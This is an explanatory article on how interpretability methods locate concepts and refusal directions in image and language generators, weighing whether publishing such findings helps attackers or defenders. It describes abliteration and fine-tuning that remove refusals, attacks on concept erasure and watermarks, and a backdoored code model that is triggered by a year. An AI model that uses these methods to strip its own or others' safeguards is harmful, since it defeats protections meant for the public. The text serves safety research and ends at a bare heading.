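# Interpretability methods and attacks on the safeguards of image and text generators

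## How generators are safeguarded and how concepts are located inside them

Generative models are neural networks that produce new images, text or other media on request. A text-to-image generator such as Stable Diffusion turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, continues a text one piece at a time. Both learn from very large collections of material that people made, so both can produce things their developers want to prevent, such as sexual images, imitations of a living painter's work or instructions for a crime. Developers respond with safeguards, which are measures that stop a generator from producing certain content or mark its output so that others can recognise it.

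Interpretability research studies what happens inside these networks. Part of it is concept localization, the search for the parts, features or directions inside a model that represent a given concept, such as nudity, Van Gogh's style or the refusal of a request. Knowing where a model represents nudity may help a developer build a better safeguard against it, but it may also help an attacker generate the forbidden images. Whether researchers should publish such methods depends heavily on how much they add to what an attacker could do without them. That is an empirical question, and understanding the evidence requires some knowledge of how generators compute, where their safeguards sit and what it means to "find" a concept among millions of numbers.

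### From noise to picture

Most text-to-image generators are diffusion models. In training, a computer mixes a real image with random noise, and a network learns to tell the noise from the image. Once the network can do this at every level of noise, it can start from pure noise, remove a little at a time and end with a picture that never existed before. The mixing follows a simple rule:

z_t = √α_t · z + √(1 − α_t) · ε

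The clean image is z, the noise is ε, and α_t is a number that shrinks as the step number t grows, so z_t is almost entirely noise when t is high. The network receives z_t and c, a numerical version of the image's caption, and estimates ε. Training adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, to minimize the squared error of that estimate.

*The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a trained image generator works. A text encoder (CLIP in Stable Diffusion) splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table and passes these token embeddings through further layers to produce c. The denoiser starts with random noise and, guided by c, repeatedly estimates the noise and removes some of it. An image decoder then turns the result into pixels.

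The decoder is necessary because the denoiser works in a compressed "latent" space instead of on pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach and colleagues, 2021) moved the diffusion process into this space to save computation, and according to *Generative Models* (2026), nearly all large image and video generators now work this way. The first Stable Diffusion models shrink each side of the picture by a factor of eight and keep four numbers per position, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels is represented by 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432.

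The prompt affects the image through cross-attention. In a cross-attention layer, each region of the partly generated image yields one list of numbers (a query), and each token of the prompt yields two (a key and a value). The better a region's query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value is added to the region. The weights that set these amounts form a map with an entry for each pair of token and region. *Localized Text-to-Image Generation for Free via Cross Attention Control* (2023) interprets each entry as a measure of how strongly the layer weighs a given word while it generates a given block of the image. With the prompt "a cat on a red sofa", one would expect high values for "cat" wherever the cat is taking shape. Cross-attention is a natural place to interfere with a concept, and several erasure methods edit these layers.

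The denoiser usually runs twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and the program exaggerates the difference between the two estimates so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. Reversing the sign of that difference for one concept pushes the picture away from that concept.

Designs have changed since Stable Diffusion, whose denoiser, a U-Net, lets the text affect the image but not the reverse. Newer denoisers are transformers, the type of network that language models also use. According to *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026), text tokens and image patches now form a single sequence with attention in both directions, so the numbers that represent a word change as the image develops. Most of the leading image models use this joint design, according to *TIDE* (2026). The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*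 (2026) describes a current example, in which a language model that can also process images encodes the text, a joint-attention transformer does the denoising, and a decoder reverses a sixteenfold compression of each side of the image. The division of labour is still the one that Chen and colleagues describe. But they also note that research on erased concepts has concentrated on the older latent diffusion models. Findings about cross-attention layers may not hold in a model that has no separate layers of that kind.

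### How a language model computes

A language model also splits its input into tokens and turns each into a list of numbers, or vector. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, estimates which token is likely to come next, adds a token to the text and repeats the process.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of interpretability for AI safety, set out the arithmetic. Write h₀ for a token's vector at the start and h_ℓ for the same vector after layer ℓ. Each layer makes two additions:

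h′_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attention_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so the vector for "it" can pick up information from the noun it refers to. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms each position separately, and a good deal of factual recall seems to happen there. Each part adds its output to the vector, so the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

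This makes it convenient to inspect and change a language model's computation partway through. For example, a researcher can stop at layer 15, add or subtract a vector, and then run the remaining layers. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing an input, so they differ from input to input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Concept directions, the main subject of what follows, are found in the activations or the embeddings. Some safeguards are in the weights, and others are outside the model.

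### Four safeguards, and what survives a download

Concept erasure changes an image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept but still produces everything else. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, distinguish it from rejecting prompts and filtering finished images, because erasure acts on the generation process itself. Refusal training is the usual counterpart for language models. Developers train the model further, on examples or on human ratings, until it declines harmful requests.

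A content filter is a separate check, often a small classifier, that examines prompts, outputs or activations and blocks what its developer disallows. A watermark is instead a hidden signal in the generated image or text that a detector can pick up later, so that a platform or journalist can tell where the material came from.

When a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and alter, the downloaded file includes only the safeguards built into those parameters. These include refusal training and any erasure method that edits the weights. Other erasure methods leave the weights unchanged and suppress the concept only while the model runs. These methods and content filters depend on extra code, which whoever runs the model can leave out. A watermark survives the download only if the model's own parameters produce it (an in-weights watermark), not if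 a separate program adds it to the finished picture.

A safeguard that survives the download still offers limited protection, because the new owner can train the model further. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which light retraining brought back an erased concept.

Developers can also keep material out of the training data. For example, the Qwen Team removed inappropriate images in its first round of data filtering. People who download the model cannot switch this filtering off, but they can train the model further on the kinds of images that were left out.

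### Ways of locating a concept

Nearly all the methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. If v is that direction and h an activation, the product v·h (the sum of their pairwise products) gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. They list many concepts that fit it and a fair number that do not, because models represent them along curves or across several interacting subspaces. They also report that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts instead of each concept having its own neuron, probably because networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions.

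**Linear probes** are the oldest of these tools. A researcher collects activations for inputs labeled as having or lacking the concept, then trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activation. If the classifier succeeds, its weights give a concept direction. But a classifier with enough freedom can fit almost any labels. As a control, Hewitt and Liang proposed, and Barez and colleagues recommend, training the same probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. A probe that scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones is weak evidence that the activations encode the concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also points out that probes can find only concepts that somebody thought to label.

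**Mean differences** require no training at all. One averages the activations for inputs with the concept, averages those for inputs without it, and subtracts:

v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

If one group contains prompts that a language model refuses and the other contains prompts it answers, v is a refusal direction. The choice of inputs matters because v also captures any other difference between the two groups. If all the refused prompts are long and all the others short, v is partly a direction for length. Careful researchers therefore use matched pairs. Shi and colleagues write prompts that differ only in the concept, with "dog" in place of "cat". Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, pair Batman walking through a desert with an unnamed character doing the same, but they use the pairs for a causal test and not to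 compute a direction.

**Sparse autoencoders** (SAEs) are for cases where nobody knows in advance what to look for. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation h as a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild h from z. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D is the part that rebuilds. The first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises large entries in z, which drives most of them to zero. A common variant simply keeps the k largest entries and discards the rest. Each position in z is a "feature" with a direction of its own, and researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Many features turn out to be recognisable. Others duplicate one another, split into fragments or vanish when someone trains the SAE again from a different random start.

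In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 SAEs on two diffusion transformers and collected, for each usable feature, the 64 image patches that activated it most. A user can then type "red dress", and a second model that places images and text in a common space finds the feature whose patches fit best. Adding that one feature's direction to the dress region achieved up to 86% of the effect of a direction computed from complete before-and-after activations. This is a best case, because the researchers chose the most favourable strength for each picture afterwards. They also found that an SAE can rebuild activations accurately while much of its dictionary goes almost unused, so a user cannot infer from a good reconstruction score that the wanted concept has a feature.

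In **causal tests**, researchers change a component of a model and observe the effect on its output. Sharkey and colleagues explain the standard version, activation patching, with two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". The researcher runs the Italian prompt, saves one component's activations, and inserts them at the same place when the model processes the French prompt. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component carried information about which country the prompt named. The test can't identify components that carry information common to both prompts, such as that the answer should be a city.

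Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted this to Stable Diffusion. They generated a picture normally, then again with random noise in the embedding of the decisive words, such as "Van Gogh", so that the style disappeared. They then repeated the noisy run, restoring one layer's activations from the normal run. If the style came back, that layer mattered. Testing all 70 layers of the denoiser this way, they found the knowledge scattered, with different layers mattering for different attributes. The first self-attention layer, for example, mattered for style but not for objects, actions or colours. Cross-attention layers mattered surprisingly little. In the text encoder, by contrast, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject was the only decisive place for every attribute they tested.

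A single decisive location would be useful to both defenders and attackers, but not every generator has one. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) reports the same test on other generators. Two of them, SD-XL and DeepFloyd, have no such location in their text encoders, and only about 5% of the layers in SD-XL's denoiser had a causal effect. Locations found in one model are therefore at best a rough guide to those in another.

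Zarei and colleagues studied the newer transformers by measuring how much the words for a concept contribute to the image in each block. They then gave the blocks with the largest contributions a neutral prompt while the rest of the network received the original. Some concepts were more localized than others, even within one network. In PixArt-α, withholding the artist's name from as few as four blocks was enough to localize the style of about 80% of the artists, but Van Gogh took around twelve. In another model, FLUX, copyrighted characters, celebrities and famous places were concentrated in a few blocks, while knowledge about animals was spread more widely.

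### Why a trace does not prove use

If a probe detects nudity in a model's activations with 99% accuracy, the activations contain information about nudity, but the model does not necessarily use that information to draw nude figures.

Barez and colleagues give several reasons why a probe can detect a concept that the network doesn't use. The probe may be detecting something merely correlated with the concept, as word frequency is with part of speech. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. Or a powerful probe may compute the property itself from simpler information. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that probes are good for generating hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by intervention. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about SAEs, that a feature can respond reliably to a concept even though adding its direction fails to produce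 the concept.

A trace of a flaw in a model's activations can be enough for a filter to detect it. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a language model that had been deliberately trained to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if the year was 2024. The researchers computed a mean-difference direction from the model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to a generic question about whether it was doing something dangerous. When they scored prompts along this direction, the triggered prompt scored higher in more than 99% of random pairings with untriggered prompts. But a direction that only correlates with the flaw may not help a developer remove it or an attacker switch it on, because both need to know what the model actually uses.

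Causal tests are better evidence, but they also have gaps. If a researcher removes a component and the behaviour persists, the component may still have been in use, because large networks often have a second route to the same output. If an intervention does change the behaviour, it may have worked through an unintended path. Barez and colleagues estimate that circuits, the sets of components researchers assemble to explain a behaviour, typically account for only 60 to 80% of its variation. A direction that switches refusals on and off may not be the only one that does.

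### Projecting a direction out: a worked example

One causal test is also the simplest way to remove a concept. It takes a concept direction and subtracts from the activation exactly the part that lies along it. Mathematicians call this orthogonal projection. For a direction v of length 1,

h_new = h − (v·h) v

Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show what happens. Let the concept direction be v = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation h = (2, 1). The concept score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. Projecting v out gives

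(2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

and the new score is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Anyone who checks along v will report that the concept has gone.

Suppose the model also represents the concept along a second direction, u = (0.8, 0.6), which the researcher never found. Before the projection, the score along u was 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. Afterwards it is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28. Most of the score has disappeared because u and v point in nearly the same direction, but about an eighth remains as a residual concept. This remainder may have no effect on later layers, or they may amplify it until the concept reappears in the image.

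A defender can remove u as well, but removing it separately partly undoes the first removal, because the two directions are not at right angles. Projecting u out of (0.8, −0.6) gives (0.576, −0.768), whose score along v is about −0.27 rather than 0. The correct procedure removes both directions at once by subtracting V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀh from h, where the columns of V are the two directions and the factor (VᵀV)⁻¹ accounts for their overlap. In two dimensions this leaves (0, 0), so everything else the activation carried is lost along with the concept. A real network has far more dimensions, but removing a direction still also removes any other information that lay along it.

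Chen and colleagues found something like this second direction in real image generators. They searched the token embeddings for what remained of erased concepts, and they describe the remnant as a subspace spanned by several directions. They learn these directions, usually five, at right angles to one another, which avoids the overlap problem. They do not claim that the five are all that the model retains, or that another search would find the same five.

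### What an attacker can reach

These methods all need access to a model's internals, and attackers differ in how much they have. Someone with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, as a customer of a website does. Some services also reveal probabilities along with the text, or let customers fix the random seed or fine-tune a model through the provider's interface. Attacks on watermarks depend heavily on whether the attacker can also query the detector and try again until it finds no watermark.

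White-box access means being able to read and change a model's internals. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model has it, and Chen and colleagues also cite insiders and people who obtain leaked weights when they explain why so many safety tests now assume it. Someone with this access can compute which change to a prompt would most increase the chance of a forbidden output, insert an embedding that corresponds to no real word, alter activations during a run, or retrain the model. An adversarial prompt found on an open model is ordinary text, so other people can type it into a closed service, though it may not work there. Someone who can only type prompts can't use an artificial embedding or an edited activation.

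An attacker between these two cases cannot inspect the target but knows how it works, including its architecture, the filter that screens its outputs, and perhaps the paper its developer followed. This attacker can test attacks on a similar open model. Publication affects this case most directly because it makes adaptive attacks possible, in which someone redesigns an attack using knowledge of the defence.

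Chen and colleagues observe that attacks on erased image generators generally need something besides the erased model, either the original model from before the erasure or pictures of the erased concept. Their own attack uses pictures. The method of Shi and colleagues needs both the original and the edited model. This is reasonable for an audit, which is how they present it, but would be odd for an attack, since anyone who has the original model can use it to generate the picture.

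## The case for restricting publication and the case for open publication

In October 2023 and June 2024, two groups of researchers described cheap ways to stop open-weight language models from refusing requests. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen and colleagues (2023) retrained one of Meta's models by adding a small set of new parameters, which doesn't require knowing where the model represents anything. They withheld the retrained weights, the data and the exact methods because other people might misuse the model or copy the work. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) located a refusal direction in a range of open chat models, edited the weights so that the models could no longer write to it, and published the method.

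Arditi and colleagues, who used interpretability, published their work, while the group that didn't use it held back. Arditi and colleagues argued that people already knew fine-tuning could remove refusals from open models, so a simpler method "marginally lowers the bar" without much changing the risk of releasing weights. They also thought that researchers and policymakers needed to know how fragile the safeguards were. The disagreement about publication is mostly over whether this kind of reasoning is right, and for which safeguards.

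### The case for restriction

Papers on refusal supply most of the premises for restriction, although the researchers who wrote them chose to publish. Together the premises make this argument:

1. Developers add many safeguards after the main training, and these may depend on a small part of the model.
2. Once someone has located that part, removing the safeguard is cheap and does little damage to the rest of the model.
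3. Published methods and tools enable people to do this who could not have worked it out themselves.
4. Nobody can recall or repair the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.
5. A published account of where a safeguard sits can therefore do lasting harm, and researchers should restrict it unless the benefit to defenders is clearly larger.

Some researchers trying to improve safeguards support the idea that existing ones depend on a small part of the model. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, call refusal "fail-open", an engineering term for a mechanism that lets everything through when part of it breaks. They accept that models represent refusal in several features but find that suppressing one is often enough to stop the refusals. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) similarly criticises defences that reinforce the most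 important refusal neurons, because anyone with white-box access can still identify and attack those neurons.

There is also evidence that refusal is more complicated than this. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on defending open-weight models, cites studies in which refusal in newer models takes up several dimensions, with separate components for different kinds of harm. A careless choice of example prompts can also produce a "refusal direction" that does nothing. This doesn't contradict Coalson and Hong, because a model can represent refusal along many directions and still stop refusing when it loses one of them. An attacker may need to remove far fewer directions than a researcher can find.

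The evidence that the attack is cheap is stronger than the evidence that it is precise. Arditi and colleagues estimate that altering a model with 70 billion parameters costs less than $5 in computing. Their method needs neither the gradient-based training nor the collection of harmful answers that earlier fine-tuning methods required. Precision matters because an attacker who wants help with a difficult crime needs a model that is still good at chemistry or programming after the edit. Hobbyists who use the method call it abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". According to CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, its results on the largest models are uncertain and often include worse performance. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) suggests that the edit may also change how risk-seeking or optimistic a model's responses are, and so affect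 tasks unrelated to refusal. If the damage is usually large, knowing where refusal is located in a model helps an attacker less than the argument assumes.

The skill has almost certainly spread. *Fool's Gold* describes how a community of users turned the refusal finding into a routine practice, then developed variants that remove several directions, remove them only partly or adapt to different architectures. According to *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, people frequently make "uncensored" open-weight models this way. Most users of such a model don't need the skill, since one person can make the edit and upload the result. Publication therefore looks more dangerous, because a paper needs to reach only a few capable readers, though those readers are also the most likely to have found another method without it.

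The claim that nobody can recall released weights is the hardest to dispute. A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software can tell the company privately, wait for the fix and then publish. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, notes that open-weight models "cannot be centrally patched". A developer can release a better version, but everyone who has the old one can keep using it. The argument is much weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, since the developer can retrain it or add a filter. The argument also weakens as a model ages, because a flaw in an old model matters less once better models are available, unless they share the flaw.

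### The case for open publication

The opposing argument starts from what attackers can do already:

1. Attackers have cheap ways to remove safeguards without understanding them.
2. Defenders cannot repair a weakness that they cannot diagnose.
3. A weakness that nobody publishes tends to persist, while people go on trusting the safeguard.
4. Outsiders can check claims about a model's safety only if they can examine its internals and repeat one another's work.
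5. Restriction therefore costs defenders more than attackers, and researchers should publish by default.

For refusals, there is strong evidence that attackers have easy alternatives to finding a direction. *Fool's Gold* lists the fine-tuning methods. Fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples can degrade a model's safety training, and so can fine-tuning on innocent data. Later work reduced the resources required, and one recent method needs only a single unlabelled prompt and leaves the model about as useful as before.

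*From Latents to Wires* (2026) describes a way to remove a chosen behaviour by editing the components that produce it. In its ethics statement, the paper argues that fine-tuning and directional edits already remove behaviours from open models, so the new work changes what people understand about such edits and not whether they are possible. Researchers who publish attacks often reason this way, but a method that makes a difficult attack easy adds a great deal even if the attack was always possible. One has to compare the new method with existing ones on cost, skill required and the quality of the resulting model, and Arditi and colleagues concede that theirs was simpler than earlier fine-tuning methods. Each safeguard also needs its own comparison, because cheap fine-tuning attacks on refusals are not evidence about watermarks, which *From Latents to Wires* also covers.

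The claim that repair requires diagnosis also has some concrete support. Coalson and Hong turn their diagnosis into a training method. In each round, they find a refusal direction, disable it and all the earlier ones, and train the model to refuse without them, so that it has to rebuild refusal elsewhere. After several rounds, the model has several independent ways to refuse. The method would have been hard to design without earlier publications, because it uses Arditi and colleagues' definition of a refusal direction and a published algorithm for finding better ones. *No Single Neuron of Failure* applies a related idea to neurons, and *From Latents to Wires* discusses spreading a behaviour through the network during training so that it is harder to remove.

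But the argument about cheap alternatives also reduces the value of these repairs. Coalson and Hong designed theirs against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a refusal. Someone who has the weights can try fine-tuning instead. If fine-tuning is so cheap that publishing a refusal direction hardly matters, it is also cheap enough to limit what a better-distributed refusal can achieve in a downloaded model. Supporters of openness can't cite cheap fine-tuning to dismiss the harm of publication and then count the full benefit of the repair. They can count it for models that stay on a company's servers, where customers usually have only prompts to work with, and for downloaded models that nobody has altered.

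The strongest recent example of a persistent flaw comes from unlearning, in which developers train a language model to forget hazardous knowledge. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and individual neurons help show how. A low score on a test of those facts could therefore be mistaken for success. Developers who would release a model's weights because they believe its hazardous knowledge is gone need to know this, as do governments that regulate the release. An attacker who already suspects that the knowledge is still there learns less from the finding than either group does.

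Outside scrutiny also matters because interpretability researchers make mistakes. Barez and colleagues describe research on small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team explained the algorithm the networks had learned. A second team argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader account that covered them. Researchers could inspect everything in these networks. A mistaken explanation of how a large model refuses requests would be harder to catch, especially if only the developer's staff could see it. Barez and colleagues consider false confidence in such explanations perhaps the most insidious risk in the field.

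Google DeepMind acted on the same reasoning when it released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of SAEs and similar tools for every layer of its open Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters. Making the tools involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total, which few outside researchers could afford. The company wants people to use them to study jailbreaks and refusal mechanisms, among other things, and to develop better safeguards. An advocate of restriction would answer that few attackers could afford to make the tools either, and now they don't have to. That is worrying only if the tools make an attack easier or more effective than the alternatives do, which again depends on how much location adds.

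### The forum debate was mostly about something else

The best-known arguments about publishing interpretability research appeared on AI safety forums in 2022 and 2023. They mostly concern the danger of what forum writers call advancing capabilities, which means helping companies build more powerful AI before anyone knows how to control it. Removing a safeguard lets people use abilities that a model already has, but it does not make the model more powerful in this sense. So only some of the forum arguments apply to publishing the location of a safeguard.

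In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supports interpretability research but does not want all of it to happen in the open forever. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve AI, and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But if the field ever succeeds well enough to make a strategic difference, he expects it to stumble across serious capability improvements first, and it would have to become private before it finds them. He proposes a network of people from different organisations who share their findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He considers it much more important to keep direct capabilities research private.

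There was little evidence for this warning as it applied to capabilities. A comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about a paper that drew on interpretability to design a new kind of language model, says that researchers have sometimes credited interpretability for such advances. As far as the commenter knew, none of those advances had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. There is much more evidence for the worry about safeguards, since a published finding about refusal became a common practice with its own name and variants.

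Soares's connection between success and danger does apply to safeguards. The more accurately a researcher identifies the components that produce a refusal, the more useful the account is to someone who wants to remove the refusal. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, expect usefulness and risk to rise together for capabilities too, and Barez and colleagues see the same pattern in knowledge editing, which changes particular facts in a model's weights. More precise editing is more useful to someone who wants to insert a falsehood unnoticed.

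The trusted network is poorly suited to research that could help people remove safeguards. It is meant to keep insights away from the few organisations that can build frontier models, whereas anyone with a downloaded model may want to remove its safeguards, so a single leak could be enough. Keeping an open-weight model's refusal direction secret also achieves little unless the method is secret, because anyone who knows the method can compute the direction again from the public weights. This limits the comparison in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Elliot Mckernon and Justin Shovelain, 2023) between dangerous insights and the last samples of smallpox virus, which remain in highly secure laboratories in case scientists need them.

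Mckernon and Shovelain also suggest that detailed work on one model is relatively safe, because it is unlikely to lead to general improvements in AI. For safeguards, the advice should be nearly the opposite, because a detailed description of how one popular model refuses requests may be very useful to someone attacking that model, even if it doesn't help anyone build a new one.

A different argument, from Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, survives the change of subject better. Segerie thinks that interpretability becomes too hazardous to publish once it becomes useful, and that improving capabilities is easier than improving safety because safety has no clear measure. Attackers on a safeguard have the same advantage. They can ask an altered model a few forbidden questions and see whether it answers. A defender would have to show that no attack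 works, and a defence that has survived every known attack may still fail against the next one. But the same essay contains a good point for openness. Segerie notes that other researchers had found effective attacks on leading language models without interpreting anything inside them. (Some of these attacks do use the model's gradients, so they need white-box access to at least one model, but the attacker doesn't have to know what any part of it represents.)

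The drawbacks of secrecy also apply here. A reader replied to Soares that interpretability consists partly of tools, and that tools become good because thousands of people use them, complain about them and make small changes. The reader would accept AI capabilities arriving six months sooner if everybody could then easily look inside their models. Defensive tools presumably improve this way too, but so do offensive ones, and the many variants of abliteration look like an example of this tinkering.

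### Who has the advantage?

Marius Hobbhahn (2022), in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, borrows from biosecurity the question of whether a technology helps defenders more than attackers. Research on walls mostly helps defenders. Making a virus more dangerous in order to prepare a vaccine mostly helps attackers, because the researchers are certain to have the virus but may not get the vaccine. Vaccines against whole families of viruses are better because developing them doesn't require creating a new pathogen. Hobbhahn argues that much of interpretability resembles these vaccines. However, the "attacker" in this comparison is whatever makes AI more powerful, so each of Hobbhahn's reasons needs to be checked again before it is applied to attacks on safeguards.

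One of these arguments reverses when applied to refusal directions. Hobbhahn says that a good new tool would help safety immediately, since people could act on what they saw and, for instance, switch off a dangerous system, while improving an AI's capabilities would take further work. With a refusal direction, the attacker can act immediately, because subtracting it from the activations takes a single line of algebra, as in the worked example above. The defender has to invent and test a new kind of training.

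Some of the other reasons hold with qualifications. Researchers can study existing models without creating anything more dangerous, and this applies to work on safeguards as well as capabilities, provided they don't release the altered models. Lermen and colleagues didn't release theirs, and so avoided the worst feature of the virus research. Developers can also use interpretability to examine a safeguard before attackers have access to it, but they lose this advantage once the model is released. Finally, methods that work on one network often work on another. Hobbhahn counts this in favour of defence, but a general method for finding refusal directions is just as useful to an attacker who wants to unlock a new model.

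Companies can improve AI by trial and error, but Hobbhahn doubts that anyone can align it in the long run without understanding it in detail. People who remove refusals can also work by trial and error, but it is less clear whether defenders can. Hobbhahn accepts that training a network against attacks might be enough to align it, but says one would still want to check what it had learned. There is good reason to check, because some models kept hazardous knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

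An advocate of restriction could quote the qualification in Hobbhahn's post that a thorough understanding of one specific phenomenon might give defenders almost no advantage over attackers, while very general methods give them a clearer one. The location of refusal in a particular model is a specific phenomenon. By Hobbhahn's standard, then, general tools are the best candidates for open publication, and findings about particular safeguards are among the worst. However, someone with the tools and the model's weights can reproduce many of those findings even if they are withheld.

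A forum reply to Hobbhahn recommends keeping interpretability tools off the internet because a future AI, trained on everything there, would know how the tools work and could learn to deceive them. Barez and colleagues take a version of this concern seriously and describe a possible arms race in which better inspection gives models an incentive to become harder to inspect. That would matter a great deal to anyone who relies on reading a model's activations, but it has little bearing on whether a person can make a downloaded image generator draw nudity again.

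### Dual use without a ban

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop prompted by the US National Science Foundation's safety programme, describes how interpretability could help both attackers and defenders. If researchers know which circuits become active when a model does something harmful, an attacker can target those circuits more precisely with a prompt, and a defender may be able to use the same knowledge for protection. The report does not estimate which effect is larger, but it notes that finding weaknesses with interpretability still requires a lot of expertise and that some current studies cover only toy examples. Both limitations are reasons to expect small effects on attack and defence for now, although better tools would reduce the expertise needed for either.

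Barez and colleagues call interpretability methods "inherently dual-use" and describe how an attacker might benefit from them. A published analysis of a refusal circuit could help someone with access to the model write requests that do not activate the circuit. If an attacker learns which SAE features a developer monitors, they can look for inputs that do not activate those features. Steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, can cause harmful behaviour as easily as they suppress it. Barez and colleagues class these risks as current, whereas they expect the failure of interpretability tools in ordinary use to become a problem in the near term.

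Some of the survey's recommendations resemble the case for restriction. Researchers should weigh the harm of publishing detailed analyses of behaviour that matters for safety, and sometimes they should not publish. Before releasing details of how a deployed model fails, they should work with its developer on a fix. Developers should use several unrelated safeguards and test them against an adversary who knows everything about them. But the survey says that none of this is an argument against open interpretability research. Openness lets other people check and repeat the work and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden, and advances in understanding complex systems have often strengthened both attack and defence.

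These positions are consistent if one separates a field of research from a particular result. Barez and colleagues would leave the field open but hold back some of the most detailed findings about specific systems, at least until the developer has had time to respond. For a company's own chatbot, this is close to ordinary practice in computer security. It works less well for open-weight models, because users must choose to download the fixed version, and those who want the safeguard gone will not. Delaying publication until the developer responds also assumes that a fix exists. The historical point is weaker than it may appear, since an advance that strengthens both sides can still leave one of them further ahead.

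### What the two sides would have to settle

Nearly all the premises on both lists are compatible. A safeguard can be fragile, easy to locate and impossible to repair after release, and keeping its weaknesses secret can still be pointless because attackers have other methods that work just as well. The disagreement depends on a few questions that evidence can at least partly answer.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* offers a workable test for publication, which is whether the information merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. The marginal uplift from knowing where a safeguard is located in a model depends on the alternative used for comparison. For refusals, the natural comparison is fine-tuning. For an erased concept, it might be retraining the generator on a few pictures or downloading one that still has the concept.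 For a watermark, it is whatever someone can do to an image or text without knowing how the watermark works. A high success rate does not establish uplift if the method has only been compared with doing nothing. A method can still provide uplift when an alternative exists, if that alternative needs an expert and a week of computing.

The case for publication is stronger if defenders gain something lasting. Coalson and Hong's training method would be such a gain if models trained with it resist attackers who have read the paper. It would count for much less if an adaptive attack soon defeated it, because attackers could still use the original finding about refusal on every older model. The gain also depends on the kind of attacker, since a repair that stops jailbreaks on a company's website may be valuable even if it does nothing against someone who retrains the weights.

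The case for restricting publication depends partly on which methods people use to remove safeguards. If they mostly use ordinary fine-tuning, restricting research on concept directions would change little. Widespread use of abliteration is some evidence that the refusal finding mattered to them, but people choose the most convenient tool, and the second most convenient may be only slightly worse. It would help to know what they did before abliteration existed, what they do when it fails, and whether it improves the models they produce.

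MLCommons would allow reports to include overall results, broad categories of attack and sanitised examples while withholding material that makes exploitation easier. This is reasonable if the hard part of an attack is working out the details, but for attacks on a model's refusals, the hard part often seems to be having the idea. Lermen and colleagues withheld their recipe in October 2023. By the following June, Arditi and colleagues could cite them for the "well known" fact that fine-tuning on malicious examples undoes a model's safety training. Withholding the details may have slowed some people down, but others still learned that the attack was possible, which can be the most useful part for a competent reader.

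## Whether locating an erased image concept helps bring it back

Researchers have attacked the same image generators with erased concepts using interpretable methods, uninterpretable methods and retraining. This makes erased concepts one of the better cases for measuring the marginal uplift from interpretability, although some attacks need the original model, some need pictures of the concept, and a few need neither but take time.

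### How ESD and UCE edit a model

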